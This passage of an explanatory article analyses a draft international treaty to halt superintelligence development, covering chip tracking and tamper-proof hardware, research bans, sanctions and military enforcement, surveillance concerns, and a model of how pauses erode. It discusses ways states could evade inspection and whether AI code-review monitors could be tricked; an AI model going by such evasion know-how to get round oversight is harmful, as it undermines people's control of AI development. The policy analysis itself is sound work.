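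Chips might eventually have built-in checks. Servers at known places could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. A regulator could also issue each chip a licence that expires unless renewed. Both methods would fail if a government could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and copy it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by the best-equipped states, which might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

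Their estimates of how soon each method could be ready, with one gap they leave open, are:

| Method | How soon |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under a year |
| Inspectors counting chips in declared data centres | Under a year |
| Satellite images of construction and power supplies | Under a year |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under two years |
| Seals and casings that reveal tampering | One to five years |
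| Chips that report their own location | Two to four years |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs a data centre both sides trust |

These estimates are two years old, but the waiting times have probably not shrunk by two years. In November 2025 the drafters of the treaty knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected them to take two to five more years. They thought adding security to existing chips might take only one or two years once governments were tracking those chips.

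Article VII of the treaty requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work. This makes the treaty much less dependent on inspection technology that may not be ready in time. But if the inspection methods were poor, many chips would sit idle, and chatbots and other AI services would become scarcer or more expensive.

### Restricting research

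Counting chips would not be enough for a long halt, because better methods let people train an equally capable model with fewer of them. The drafters assume that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. If the right limit today is 16 H100s, it would be about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters consider neither clearly possible nor morally desirable.

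They therefore want to restrict research too, although they admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Article VIII covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this work would continue under monitoring. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general AI abilities.

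The drafters' main precedent for a ban on publishing AI research is a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens worked it out themselves. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would affect far more people than the nuclear law did, and a challenge to it would almost certainly reach the Court.

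Checking restrictions on AI research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, five of which would discourage violations rather than detect them. To find secret projects, governments could use whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Known AI companies would have auditors on site, monitoring software on employees' computers, and AI systems that read their code for signs of banned research. Inspectors would also review training runs on monitored chips, to stop secret projects from using the biggest data centres to apply their discoveries.

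Whistleblowing and interviews could begin at once. America's financial regulator already gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Most methods for checking what chips are doing still need substantial research. Automated code review is promising, but somebody would have to show that a company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI reading it. Scher includes lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability.

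The number of people to watch is fairly small for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. Most would probably obey a law that threatened them with prison, and investors would leave the field. He guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

If he is right, and if progress is proportional to effort, methods developed with 10% of the previous effort would take ten years to improve as much as they now do in one. The limit of 16 H100s would then have to fall to about five after a decade, rather than after a year. Assuming proportionality is generous, though, because one clever idea can be worth years of steady work. The drafters note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of progress at once.

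The estimate also depends on people doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists, so fewer people could reveal it. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. He regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Much of the experimental work behind recent models needed so few chips that he knows of no way to find every cluster that could do it. He is "uncertain" whether countries could verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

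### Penalties, sanctions and force

Each country would punish its own citizens and set the sentences in national law. The drafters require only that the penalties be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In America, the Sanders-Casar bill's prison terms of up to 20 years could serve this purpose. The drafters also suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity.

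Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, while chip sales between members would normally be allowed under supervision. This would give countries with no prospect of building frontier AI a good reason to join, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did by offering its members peaceful nuclear technology. It would be a weaker reason for China, which is building its own chip industry.

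If a country broke the rules, others could ask it for an explanation, which it would have to give within five days. The council could then order extra monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block any of these steps against itself, but smaller members could not.

The MIRI draft treaty requires more of compliant members than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Every member of the MIRI treaty must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty.

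Article XII describes possible measures. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in an emergency. After that, a member with credible evidence could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat a measured operation as a provocation.

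The drafters cite American and Israeli operations against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack around 2010 and the air strikes of June 2025. They stress that a precedent shows that governments can do something, not that it will work. Enforcement failed with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions.

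### Could enforcement start a war?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, and Article XII would turn part of that view into law. A government could attack on bad information, as America and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. A data centre would be easier to hide than a chemical weapons factory. The attacking country would judge the evidence itself, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. America and China could each veto any criticism of their own attacks.

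The drafters answer that governments would act against a project they thought could kill everyone, regardless of a treaty's terms. They argue that stating this openly would deter such projects better than leaving it implied, and that written limits on the use of force would make it harder to abuse.

That is a fair argument about a small country outside the treaty, although such a country would not have agreed to its terms. International law lets states defend themselves against armed attack, and few lawyers would accept that training a model is one. The argument is much less convincing for the two main members. Any American president would treat a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas as a provocation, whatever the treaty said. The threat of a strike would therefore be least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

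The drafters mention an alternative that seems better suited to two nuclear powers. Each could let the other install switches in its clusters that would permanently shut down the chips. A government that caught its rival cheating could then act without a military attack. But both sides would need chips that neither could tamper with, which nobody can yet make, and a government might use the switches in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

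### Surveillance, and a council of two

The treaty would also require governments to monitor many of their own citizens. Researchers might have to give interviews to foreign officials, report job changes and work on monitored computers. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, such measures could enable political repression or suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programs fairly harmless in this respect and some other measures much more dangerous.

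The drafters acknowledge that a dictatorship could abuse parts of their treaty, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers and supervision by several countries could limit the abuse. Their comparison assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, which they otherwise doubt. For readers who share that doubt, the relevant comparison is between the treaty's surveillance and the risk of extinction, while those who don't may prefer to use ordinary regulation to prevent a takeover by a few executives.

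This objection grows stronger the longer the treaty lasts. A few thousand people might accept two years of monitoring in exchange for generous pay. The restrictions would be harder to justify for a student who was not yet born when the treaty began. A long treaty would also give governments decades to find other uses for the records.

Another worry is that two governments would control the treaty. A company in Brazil that wanted to train a translation model with 10^23 operations would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their suggestions, and any amendment it agreed to would bind every member. The two governments on the council would also see all the information that inspectors collected, including details of other countries' projects.

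The drafters reply that these two governments lead in AI, that no treaty could work without them, and that a small council can respond faster when the technology changes. They expect other countries to join for access to chips and for their own safety, and the council could admit more members. The limits would apply equally to all, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. But American and Chinese companies already have the most capable models and could keep selling access to them, while everyone else would lose the chance to catch up.

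### What a short pause needs, and what a permanent ban needs

A halt of only a few months does not require monitoring most of the world's chips, because a small cluster could not finish a forbidden run before the halt ended. The drafters' figures imply that a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations. From that rate, one can calculate the smallest cluster that could exceed each threshold before the halt ended, assuming that training methods stay the same.

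| Length of halt | Limit of 10^26 operations | Limit of 10^25 operations | Limit of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6,400 H100s | 640 H100s | 64 H100s |
| Two years | 1,600 H100s | 160 H100s | 16 H100s |
| Ten years | 320 H100s | 32 H100s | 3 H100s |

For a six-month pause on runs above 10^26 operations, inspectors could concentrate on clusters of more than about 6,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies probably know about most of these already, and inspectors could start counting chips without waiting for new technology. A ten-year halt at 10^24 would in theory have to cover clusters of three or four chips, which could finish such a run in that time. Nobody would train one model for ten years, so the bottom row of the table exaggerates the difficulty. But better training methods would make enforcement harder. At the drafters' rate of improvement, a run of 10^24 operations after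 ten years would match one that needed 6 × 10^28 at the start.

A pause of less than a year could therefore do without research restrictions, though this would leave some overhang. A permanent ban would need those restrictions, and it would also have to cover more countries. The drafters think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. Two governments could manage a one-year pause between themselves, but a ban would eventually need members, inspectors and sanctions in every country with enough chips, and the number of such countries will probably grow.

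Even a pause of a few years could become harder to police as it went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop together, one six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the country behind secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the point where its rival had stopped. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips.

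The rival therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and it has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries carried out safety research that the other could verify, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would instead keep it worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

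The exact months depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed rate of progress, so they are a poor basis for planning a treaty. The mechanism is more reliable, and it depends on computing power continuing to grow. The MIRI draft addresses that growth by letting the council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. A ban lasting decades would probably need such a cap, though a short pause could do without one.

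A ban could go further and remove existing chips. The drafters estimate that a country that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more to reach superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. They rejected this option because people would lose the AI services they already use. Their treaty would keep the chips running under supervision, even though this gives other countries less warning.

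### Whether the treaty would still work

The drafters judged that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. One of their assumptions has already weakened. They wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much, so inspectors could focus on training and let companies run those models fairly freely. But METR's assessment suggested that by autumn 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research substantially.

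The drafters had explained that if a model that can substantially automate AI research already exists, governments must monitor how people use it, which is more invasive than checking that nobody trains a new one. A treaty signed now would probably need inspectors, or AI systems they trusted, to examine what people ask models to do. It would also have to deal with the open-weight models already in circulation, a problem that grows with each release.

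The drafters also conceded that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and neither government has since moved close to it. They therefore suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration, a hotline like the one Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up, annual confidential reports on the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Each step would be useful on its own, and governments would learn how to inspect data centres before their security depended on it.

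A signed treaty might not last as long as its drafters want. They expect leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.
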